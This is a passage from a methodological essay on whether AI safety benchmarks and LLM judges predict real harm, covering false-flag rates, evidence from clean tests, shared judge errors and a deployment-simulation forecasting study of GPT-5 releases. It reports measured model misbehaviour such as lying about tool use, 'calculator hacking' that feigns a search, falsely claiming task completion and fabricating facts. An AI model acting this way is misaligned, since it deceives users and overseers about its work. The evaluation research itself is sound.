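Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would barely help, because the 100 false flags would remain. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. At Pinterest, a language model labels a sample of content every day, and they write its instructions to keep false positives low, provided it still catches enough violations.

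Rates this low are realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 10 per 100,000. The company compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

The same judge would look excellent on a benchmark where a model gave unsafe responses to 15% of the prompts. Fewer than 1% of the judge's flags would be false, and a perfect predictor's AUC would be 0.99. A company that checked its judge only on benchmark responses could easily miss how badly the judge would do on real traffic.

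If a company knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the apparent rate:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. In the example it recovers the 10 per 100,000, but the result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the company assumed 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate 21 per 100,000, and if it assumed 0.11%, it would get a negative number. Even to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags.

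False flags can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model misbehaves twice as often as the first, in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, but its writing style triggers slightly fewer false flags, at a rate of 0.08%. Its apparent rate of misbehavior is 98 per 100,000, so it looks safer than the first model.

Even if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, its false flags add noise to the measured rates. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 per 100,000 across models, and the company labels 100,000 conversations from each. False flags then lower the reliability of the measured rates from about 0.69 to about 0.16, which lowers the ceiling for an error-free benchmark from 0.83 to 0.40.

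The most direct remedy is human review of the flags. If reviewers cleared 95 of the 100 false flags and kept the 9 correct ones, the ceiling on the AUC would rise from 0.54 to 0.82. But reviewers also disagree. OpenAI reports agreement of 71% to 77% between clinicians who rated responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. Overall agreement can also be misleading when flags are rare. If two judges each flag 10 of 1,000 conversations, but never the same one, they still agree on 98% of the conversations.

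The AUC of 0.54 depends heavily on the assumption about mislabelling. Dobi and colleagues find that their labeller's false positives mostly fall just short of a violation and are rarely innocent content. A good predictor of harm would probably give such borderline cases high scores too. If it ranked the 10 harmful conversations first, the 100 borderline ones next and everything else last, its AUC against the labels would be almost exactly 1. An AUC well above 0.54 could therefore occur without any miscalculation, because the predictor gives high scores to the same borderline conversations that the labeller wrongly marks as harmful.

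### How much a clean test can prove

A test can also have too few prompts to reveal a rare failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result (no harmful responses) should shift someone's beliefs. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model's rate of harmful responses is at some worrying level with the hypothesis that it is half that. The strength of the evidence is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

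AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1% and the lower rate 0.5%, the evidence for the lower rate is

clean result: (0.995 ÷ 0.99)^520 ≈ 13.7

exactly one failure: 0.5 × (0.995 ÷ 0.99)^519 ≈ 6.8

If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, the lower one is about 14 times as likely as the higher one after a clean result, and about 7 times as likely after one failure. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. The clean result provides 3.78 bits and the single failure 2.77, so the clean result is about 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate.

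| Worrying rate | Clean result | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards safety | 2.77 bits towards safety |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards safety | 0.88 bits towards safety |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards safety | 0.63 bits towards danger |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards safety | 0.96 bits towards danger |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the worrying rate is about 0.133%. At lower rates the failure is stronger evidence, and at higher rates the clean result is. At about 0.27%, one failure is no evidence either way, and above that it also favours safety. For example, a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure suggests a lower rate. The figure of 1.4 therefore compares two results that both favour safety.

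Kaur writes in the abstract that the clean result outweighs "a single reproduced failure", but these calculations cover one failure within a single run. Reproducing a failure instead tests whether the model can produce the harmful response at all. If the testers' procedure would mistakenly report a reproduced failure 5% of the time, such a report multiplies the odds that the model can produce the response by 20. A clean result hardly changes those odds, because testing can easily miss a rare failure. Kaur says that comparing the two figures is invalid.

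The number of prompts needed grows as harm becomes rarer. If the worrying rate of harm is 1%, it takes 458 clean prompts to multiply the odds of safety by 10. It takes 4,602 at a rate of 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double those odds if the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%.

Kaur applies this reasoning to eight evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven of the eight are big enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. None is big enough for that to hold at a harm rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

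Comparing two models is harder. None of the suites has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance is 15% for XSTest, the smallest, 23% for AdvBench and 59% for SafetyBench, the largest. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

This audit uses only the number of items in each suite and assumed harm rates. It doesn't account for the quality of the suites or for differences in what they test. For example, XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The results are also optimistic because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. If prompts come in families of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses in the same family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

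More skilful testing can help where adding prompts can't. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team provides 3.17 bits of evidence, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts when the worrying rate is 0.1%. The percentages are illustrative, and measuring them would require reference models known to be dangerous or safe.

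Adding prompts eases Kaur's limit, which comes from having too few tests, but it does not ease the limits from noisy outcomes. A company that labelled a billion conversations with the judge above would know the apparent rate of 109 per 100,000 very precisely, but 92% of its flags would still be false. In a test of 4,602 prompts, the same judge would also wrongly flag about five responses from a perfectly safe model. Unless people checked the flags, the model would get a clean result only 1% of the time.

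### When one event decides the matter

Some researchers would object that correlation is the wrong target for catastrophic risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a system's very good average performance can hide rare, severe failures, and that these failures are what matter when losses have a long tail. The paper points to nuclear regulators, who require several independent layers of protection rather than judging safety by the expected outcome.

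The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose 20 models have evenly spaced benchmark scores and one of them causes a disaster that dwarfs all other harm. The correlation between score and harm then depends entirely on where that model ranked. It is 0.38 if the model had the worst score, about zero if it was in the middle and −0.38 if it had the best.

For such risks, a benchmark's correlation with past harm should carry little weight in a release decision, whether that correlation is high or low. Correlation can still be useful for harms that recur, such as fraud or bad medical advice, because a company sees enough cases to learn from. For harms so rare that clean benchmark results can't certify safety, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

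Evaluators can measure near misses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes forecasts that give every test input a continuous risk score, such as the probability of a harmful response, and extrapolate from the highest scores to the much larger number of inputs the model receives after release. These scores are informative even if the test produces no failures. But if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, the forecast will tend to be too low.

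## When the benchmark and the outcome share errors

If the same errors affect both a benchmark and the record of harm, the two can agree for reasons unrelated to harm, and the ceiling on their correlation no longer holds. This is a form of criterion contamination, which the National Research Council warns is most serious when the irrelevant influence on the criterion (here, the record of harm) also correlates with the test. Unlike random noise in the record, such an influence can raise or lower the correlation, by different amounts for different benchmarks.

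### Adding shared errors to the formula

The covariance between score and recorded outcome has four terms, and Spearman's derivation sets three of them to zero. One of the three pairs the benchmark error with the recording error. If these errors correlate, their covariance is the error correlation times the two errors' standard deviations. Dividing by the observed standard deviations, as before, gives

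observed correlation = true correlation × √(benchmark reliability × criterion reliability) + error correlation × √(benchmark error share × criterion error share)

A measure's error share is 1 minus its reliability. In the running example, the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.36, so the error shares are 0.20 and 0.64. With a true correlation of 0.50 and an error correlation of 0.60, the two terms are about 0.27 and 0.21, which add up to an expected correlation of 0.48. A researcher who assumed independent errors would divide 0.48 by the ceiling of 0.54 and report a true correlation of 0.90.

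| Error correlation | Observed correlation (true value 0.50) | After dividing by the ceiling | Observed correlation (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.32 |

If the errors correlated at 0.60, a benchmark unrelated to harm would still correlate with the record at 0.21, and the correction would raise this to 0.40.

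Shared errors can also make the worse of two benchmarks look better. Suppose a second benchmark is equally reliable, has a true correlation of 0.80 and shares no errors with the record. Its expected correlation is 0.43, lower than the first benchmark's 0.48. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulated comparisons of medical tests. An imperfect reference strongly distorted differences in accuracy only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

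Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, use a fuller formula that also includes the correlations between each measure's error and the other measure's true score. In one of their examples, these two correlations are 0.10, both reliabilities are 0.80, and the true correlation and the error correlation are both 0.50. The observed correlation is then 0.58, which is higher than the true one even though both measures contain errors.

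If researchers knew the error correlation, they could subtract its contribution before dividing: (0.48 − 0.21) ÷ 0.54 = 0.50. Saccenti and colleagues derive corrections of this kind for laboratory data. Researchers usually don't know the error correlation for safety benchmarks, so it helps to know how correlated errors arise.

### One judge for both measures

The same language model may label both the test responses and the real conversations. If it favours some of the tested models over others, for example because of their writing style, this bias affects both the benchmark and the outcome and inflates the agreement between them.

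*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of favouritism in language models used to judge factual accuracy. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own provider. A safety judge could similarly miss a harm that related models also miss.

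Using the same judge for the benchmark and the outcome is hard to avoid when a company wants comparable numbers. Williams and colleagues, for instance, used the same measurement procedure for their predicted and observed rates. Two benchmarks with the same judge can also give similar results because they share the judge's errors.

Estimating reliability with the same judge hides the shared error. Suppose that in the running example the judge's quirk makes up 60% of the error variance in each measure, which produces the error correlation of 0.60. If a researcher reruns that judge, the quirk recurs and counts as a real difference between models. The estimated reliabilities rise to 0.92 and 0.74, and the ceiling rises from 0.54 to 0.83. The observed correlation of 0.48 is now well below the ceiling and shows no sign of contamination.

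### Benchmarks built from past incidents

A designer who wants realistic benchmark items may base them on an incident database. If someone later checks the benchmark against the same database, chance patterns in the database have already influenced the items.

In a hypothetical example, 40 incidents are spread by chance among ten equally harmful and equally popular models. The benchmark's designer writes one item from each incident. Each model has a 50% chance of failing an item that came from its own incident and a 10% chance of failing any other. A model with 8 incidents would fail about 7 items, and a model with 1 incident would fail about 4. On a single run, the expected correlation between failures and incidents is about 0.35. Averaging many runs would push the correlation towards 1, because the averages would follow the incident counts more closely. A more reliable benchmark would therefore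 appear to predict harm better, even though the models are equally harmful.

Checking the benchmark against incidents that happened after its designer finished the items removes this effect. It also reveals an opposite problem, which is that developers may train their models on well-known incidents. This training improves scores on the related items without necessarily making the models safer elsewhere.

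### Scores that trigger safeguards

A benchmark can also influence the harm it is supposed to predict. In the invented example below, a company adds a filter to any model that gives unsafe responses to more than 25% of the test prompts. The filter stops 80% of the harmful responses.

| Model | Unsafe on the test | Harmful responses per 100,000 without a filter | Harmful responses per 100,000 after release |
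|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| C | 30% | 30 | 6 |
| D | 40% | 40 | 8 |

The correlation between score and harm would have been 1 without the filter, but after release it is −0.42. The record may be perfectly accurate, since the benchmark identified the right models and so allowed the company to reduce the harm. A researcher who saw only the first and last columns would conclude that the benchmark was worse than useless.

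This lowers the measured agreement between the benchmark and the outcome, and the correction for attenuation cannot fix it because measurement error is not the cause. Researchers who want to predict harm from the released product should run the benchmark on the model with its filter in place. If they want to know whether the benchmark detects dangerous models, the company can label responses before the filter acts on them.

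### Use and publicity

On a logarithmic scale, a model's expected incident count is the sum of its use and its harm per use. Suppose use varies three times as much as harm per use (in variance), the two are unrelated, and a benchmark's unsafe rate has a correlation of 0.60 with harm per use. Its correlation with total counts depends on how it relates to use:

| Correlation between unsafe rate and use | Correlation between unsafe rate and total incidents |
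|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 |

The first row may be the most realistic. Large developers tend to have the most users and can also afford more safety training. If their models score well but appear in the most incident reports, a useful benchmark could look almost worthless. Dividing incidents by use removes this part of the problem.

Publicity can have the opposite effect. A poor published score may lead journalists and researchers to look for failures that would otherwise go unrecorded. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the medical equivalent, diagnostic review bias. A doctor who knows that a first test was positive may examine the second one more carefully and find more disease. In both cases the extra attention inflates agreement between the two measures, and dividing recorded failures by use doesn't remove that inflation.

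### Is general capability a contaminant?

Researchers disagree about how to treat a model's general ability. The best-known evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested dozens of models that are now old. The researchers combined scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language into a capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation across their 26 chat models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models followed that score.

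| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on all of these, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues argue that developers could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". They add that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good.

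A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still predict harm well. A model that knows more medicine will probably give dangerous advice by mistake less often. In such cases capability itself reduces harm, so a benchmark can predict harm by tracking capability. The effect may reverse in deliberate misuse, since a more capable model can give a criminal better help. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction between accidents and misuse.

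Capability contaminates the comparison when it affects recorded harm but not harm per use. If more capable models attract more users and therefore more incident reports, a benchmark that tracks capability will correlate with total incidents even if it measures nothing about safety. A customer who wants to avoid bad medical advice may not mind that a benchmark mostly measures knowledge, but a developer who claims that its safety training worked needs evidence that the benchmark also measures something besides knowledge.

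Researchers can test for this with a partial correlation, which estimates the relation between two measures that remains after removing what a third can predict. If *r* is the correlation between benchmark and harm, and *c* and *d* are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

(*r* − *cd*) ÷ √((1 − *c*²)(1 − *d*²))

With *r* = 0.50, *c* = 0.70 and *d* = 0.60, the partial correlation after adjusting for capability is 0.14, so most of the benchmark's predictive value comes from capability. Errors in the capability measure weaken this adjustment. If the measure's reliability were 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.29, and the benchmark would seem to add about twice as much as it does.

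A newer study suggests that capability and safety are less consistently linked than the highest figures in the table imply. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the capability of about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, using two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA. More capable models tended to be better at customer-service tasks (a rank correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). They were hardly different in resisting jailbreaks (0.08), which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. When the study was expanded to about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, although chance could explain both changes.

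The scoring rule matters too. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in their study, tests whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU across 20 models. The share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 in the first nine models tested. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so incompetence can improve a model's score. That score may fairly predict the harm the model will do now, but it is little help in predicting what a more competent successor would do.

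Wang and colleagues used test scenarios as their outcomes rather than records of real harm, so their study cannot show whether capability explains the link between benchmarks and harm after release. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that the relation between capability scores and robust safety remains poorly understood. Researchers should probably report a benchmark's correlation with harm both before and after adjusting for capability, because the two correlations measure different things.

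### Perfect agreement with the wrong label

Contamination can also make a benchmark's agreement with a proxy label uninformative about harm. Xiao (2026) proves this for the AUC in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*.

Suppose a filter gives each message a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy label is "positive" whenever the score is above one half. The filter then has an AUC of 1 against the proxy, because every positive message scores above every negative one. Now suppose the behaviour of interest matches the proxy label in a share *a* of messages and is the opposite in the rest, regardless of the exact score. Draw one message with the behaviour and one without it:

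- With probability *a*², the first is in the upper half of the scores and the second is in the lower half, so the first always scores higher.
- With probability (1 − *a*)², their positions are reversed, so the first always scores lower.
- With probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), both are in the same half, so the first scores higher half the time.

The AUC for the behaviour is therefore *a*² + *a*(1 − *a*), which equals *a*. Depending on *a*, it can take any value from 0 to 1 while the filter's agreement with the proxy stays perfect. (At *a* = 1 the proxy and the behaviour would be identical, so Xiao uses a slightly different example to show that an AUC of 1 is possible even when they differ.)

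The result shows what could happen, not what usually does. Xiao also gives a condition under which agreement with the proxy carries over to the behaviour. Xiao compares the score distribution of messages that are positive on the proxy with that of messages that show the behaviour, and does the same for the negatives. If the probability of any set of scores differs by at most 0.10 in each comparison, the two AUCs can't differ by more than 0.20. In the example, *a* = 0.90 meets this condition, and the AUC for the behaviour is 0.90.

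Checking the condition requires both labels for the same cases. Xiao couldn't do this for the study's filter. The filter had an AUC of 0.998 on old data labelled with a proxy and 0.76 on new data labelled by behaviour. Because both the data and the labels differ, the drop doesn't measure the effect of contamination.

### Incorporation bias in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard, the best available judgment of who has the disease. Incorporation bias occurs when the test's result is part of that judgment. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict surgery for a broken finger. Surgeons use the X-ray to decide whether to operate, so it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict.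 An incident database that includes the results of safety tests, as the AIID does, creates the same problem for benchmarks.

The bias is easy to find in published work. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examined 18 studies of a blood test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the reference standard included another test used for comparison. Only 2 of the 18 reported whether the people interpreting one result knew the others.

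Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, separate incorporation bias from errors that come from a shared source. They reviewed 44 studies of AI programs that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In at least 33, the researchers compared the program's output with a person's reading of the same image. The output did not affect that reading, so this was not incorporation bias. But a single X-ray shows only about 27% of the disease that tissue samples confirm, so the program and the person both miss disease that the image doesn't show.

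Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what this could mean for a program that finds 90% of the cases a human reader finds and flags 2% of the rest. If it simply reproduced the reader's judgments with those error rates, its sensitivity to the disease would be

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

A real program might do better or worse, depending on whether it detects things that readers miss. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when measured against two people's readings of the same images, but 47.9% in another study that measured it against separate three-dimensional scans. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the reference standard may explain only part of the gap.

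AI safety has a close parallel, because benchmark scores and labels on real conversations are usually both based only on text. Agreement between them is therefore much stronger evidence about what models write than about what happens to people afterwards.

### Checks for shared errors

Four checks can help, but they work on different problems.

| Problem | Change the judge | Use an independent outcome | Blind the labellers | Compare with the ceiling |
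|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge for both measures | Removes part of it | Removes it | Helps if the judge favours models it recognises | Detects only strong cases |
| Items built from the record | No help | Removes it | No help | Detects only strong cases |
| Use and publicity | No help | Helps if the outcome depends on neither | Helps if reputation affects the labels | Detects only strong cases |
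| Safeguards triggered by scores | No help | No help | No help | No help |

**Changing the judge** is the easiest check. A researcher relabels the outcomes with a second judge and sees whether the correlation falls. But the second judge may make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and measured their errors against trusted labels. The errors of GPT, Claude and Grok judges correlated at 0.56 on average on a general dataset and 0.60 on one about safety. On the general dataset, leading judges from different companies shared errors about as much (0.42) as different Gemini models did (0.40).

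Leading judges shared far fewer errors with smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.07. Suppose the error correlation of 0.60 in the running example came entirely from the judge, and these judge correlations also held for errors in each model's overall rate. Switching to another leading judge, with an error correlation of 0.56, would lower the corrected value only from 0.90 to 0.72. Switching to a small open judge would lower it to 0.53, close to the true 0.50. This calculation ignores the lower accuracy of the small judges, which were right about 66% of the time on the general dataset, compared with 92% for GPT, Claude and Grok. The correlations also describe errors on individual items, and errors in overall rates could be more or less similar.

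Using a different type of software as the judge may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. That pattern is a warning sign, but noise in the human labels can also produce it.

Wang and colleagues used this check. They scored both AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks with judges from OpenAI, and found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for capability. When they replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini, the correlation fell to 0.67. The shared judge was therefore probably not the main reason for the agreement, although Gemini may share some of the OpenAI judges' errors.

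An independent outcome is a stronger check because it can remove errors that all automated judges share. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) show how much difference this can make in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They interviewed 110 people twice, once about their life history and once directly about symptoms of depression. Answers in the symptom interview determined each person's depression score. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to predict that score from a transcript of one interview or the other.

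| Transcript that the model read | Correlation with the score from the symptom interview | Correlation with a separate questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom interview | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Life-history interview | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Reading the symptom interview gave the model a large advantage when the outcome came from the same interview, but none when it came from the questionnaire. Li and colleagues conclude that the 0.90 is better evidence of reliability (agreement between two raters of the same material) than of validity. For a safety benchmark, an outcome comparable to the questionnaire might be injuries that doctors identify without seeing any benchmark or automated label.

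**Blinding** means hiding the model's name and benchmark score from whoever labels the outcomes, so that they don't search harder for harm from a model with a bad reputation. Labellers may still recognize a model's writing style, so researchers should also test whether labellers can guess which model wrote a response. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that blinding doesn't help when two measures use the same information and therefore miss the same cases.

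A correlation above the ceiling is a reason to look for shared errors if chance is an unlikely explanation. In the depression study, the symptom score had an internal consistency of 0.66, so the ceiling for an error-free predictor would be √0.66, or 0.81, but the observed correlation was 0.90. Internal consistency treats the choice of symptom questions as a source of error, but the model had read the answers to those same questions. Agreement between raters on a single symptom was typically 0.93, and using that figure instead would raise the ceiling to 0.96, above the observed correlation.

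A correlation above the ceiling can still reflect a real relation. Nimon and colleagues compared average reading and writing scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, across 13 states. They treated averages over several years as the true scores, and these had a correlation of 0.91. The observed correlation for 2011 was 0.90, above the ceiling of 0.68, and Spearman's correction raised it to 1.33, which is impossible for a correlation. Shared errors had roughly cancelled the effect of noise, so the uncorrected figure was more accurate than the corrected one.

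An observed correlation below the ceiling is weak evidence that a benchmark is free of contamination. In the running example, where the true correlation is 0.50, the expected observed correlation would exceed the ceiling of 0.54 only if the errors had a correlation above 0.75. If the benchmark had no true relation to harm, even perfectly shared errors would produce an observed correlation of only 0.36.

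## What predictive studies have found

Few researchers have compared a model's safety test results with a record of what the model did after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made the largest such comparison. They could use private conversations, and they published their failed forecasts along with the successful ones. Other researchers have compared test results with sales, medical decisions and laboratory work. None of these studies estimated an upper bound on predictive accuracy, though several contain much of the data needed for one.

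### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of categories to track.
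4. Have a language model label every reply, and use the rate in each category as the forecast. Fix the forecast and the labelling instructions.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real conversations, and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The new model receives the same request, and if it invents a search result, the labeller counts that as lying about tools. Because the requests are a random sample of what people ask, the forecast reflects how common each kind of request is.

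The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

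The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts when it releases a model, and they are the closest thing in the study to an ordinary safety benchmark. The prompts cover nine of the categories, giving 27 cases across three releases. The table shows how often each method got the direction right.

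| Change in the real rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

When the researchers included the categories that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation was still right for 84% of the larger changes.

The simulation's lead in the first row comes from five cases, three of which are about extremism. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the benchmark predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6. Without these three cases, the simulation gets 9 of the 10 larger changes right and the benchmark gets 7. But the three cases should still count, because developers often have tests that every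 model passes, and such tests can't detect a change.

The 27 cases also provide less evidence than 27 independent cases would, because they come from only three releases. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted a fall in all nine categories and was correct for six.

### Predicting the rate itself

The next table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 rate is what someone would forecast if they assumed no change.

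| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Simulation's forecast | Actual GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It wrongly predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would fall sharply, but both rose. Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though the model had run a search. The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have given a figure about 3 times too low.

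Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.66). Calculator hacking alone does not explain this, because the assumption of no change still scores slightly better on average when that category is left out. The first version of the analysis had looked better for the simulation (*p* = 0.20), partly because someone had entered the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found the error and report the corrected result.

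Challenging Prompts does not directly give a rate for real use, because its prompts are much harder than ordinary requests. The researchers fitted a line relating each category's benchmark scores to its real rates for the three earlier models, and used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate than these forecasts in six of the nine categories (*p* = 0.047). However, the researchers found and fixed a mistake in the benchmark's forecasts after seeing the outcomes, which weakens the comparison, and they advise against treating the result as confirmatory.

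Perfect scores led to inaccurate forecasts here too. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks

The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, comes mostly from differences between categories and not between models. The rates published for GPT-5.4 show how much:

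| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Correlation with actual rates across 20 categories |
|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 0.88 |
| No change from GPT-5.2 | 0.87 |

The second forecast does almost as well without any information about GPT-5.4. In both models, fabricated facts were more than 50 times as common as unsafe replies about self-harm.

A harder test is to correlate the predicted changes with the actual changes. On the same logarithmic scale, this correlation is 0.39 across the 20 categories, or 0.73 excluding calculator hacking. Even these figures may be too high. Both changes start from the same measured GPT-5.2 rate, so an error in that rate would push them in the same direction.

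The Challenging Prompts results show the same contrast. For GPT-5.4, the benchmark's failure rates have a rank correlation of 0.78 with real failure rates across the nine categories. Within a single category, the rank correlation across the four releases averages only about 0.35, excluding extremism, where the scores never varied. The second figure is the relevant one for choosing between models, but it comes from four models by one company, so the true value could easily be close to zero or much higher.

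### How steady the outcome is

The low correlation across releases could reflect a weakness in the benchmark or an unreliable outcome measure. Williams and colleagues did not estimate the reliability of the real rates, but they examined how much the rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use. In the median category, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one release to the next. Changes between releases tended to be larger than the weekly variation only in the most variable categories.

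Some of the weekly variation is probably real, since OpenAI updated its standing instructions to the models during these periods, but it has the same effect as noise on a forecast of a release's typical behaviour. If the weekly variation in a category had the same variance as the real differences between releases, a single week's rate would have a reliability of 0.50. GPT-5.4's two-week outcome period would raise the reliability to 0.67, and an error-free forecast would then have a correlation ceiling of 0.82. The ceiling would be lower if the rates drifted slowly, because neighbouring weeks would share much of the same error.

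OpenAI has the weekly rates for each release and category that it would need to calculate a real ceiling, but it does not have enough releases. It would need many more than four, though it could partly make up for the shortage by comparing models that it runs at the same time.

The researchers also found a more practical limit by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because this forecast used the right model and the right conversations, any remaining gap between its rates and the real ones had to come from the test setup or from chance. This gap was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. The worst failures may therefore reflect an engineering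 problem more than a limit on prediction.

The agreement is also weaker evidence about harm than about behaviour, because GPT-5 labelled the simulated and real replies but not what happened to the user afterwards.

### Using public conversations

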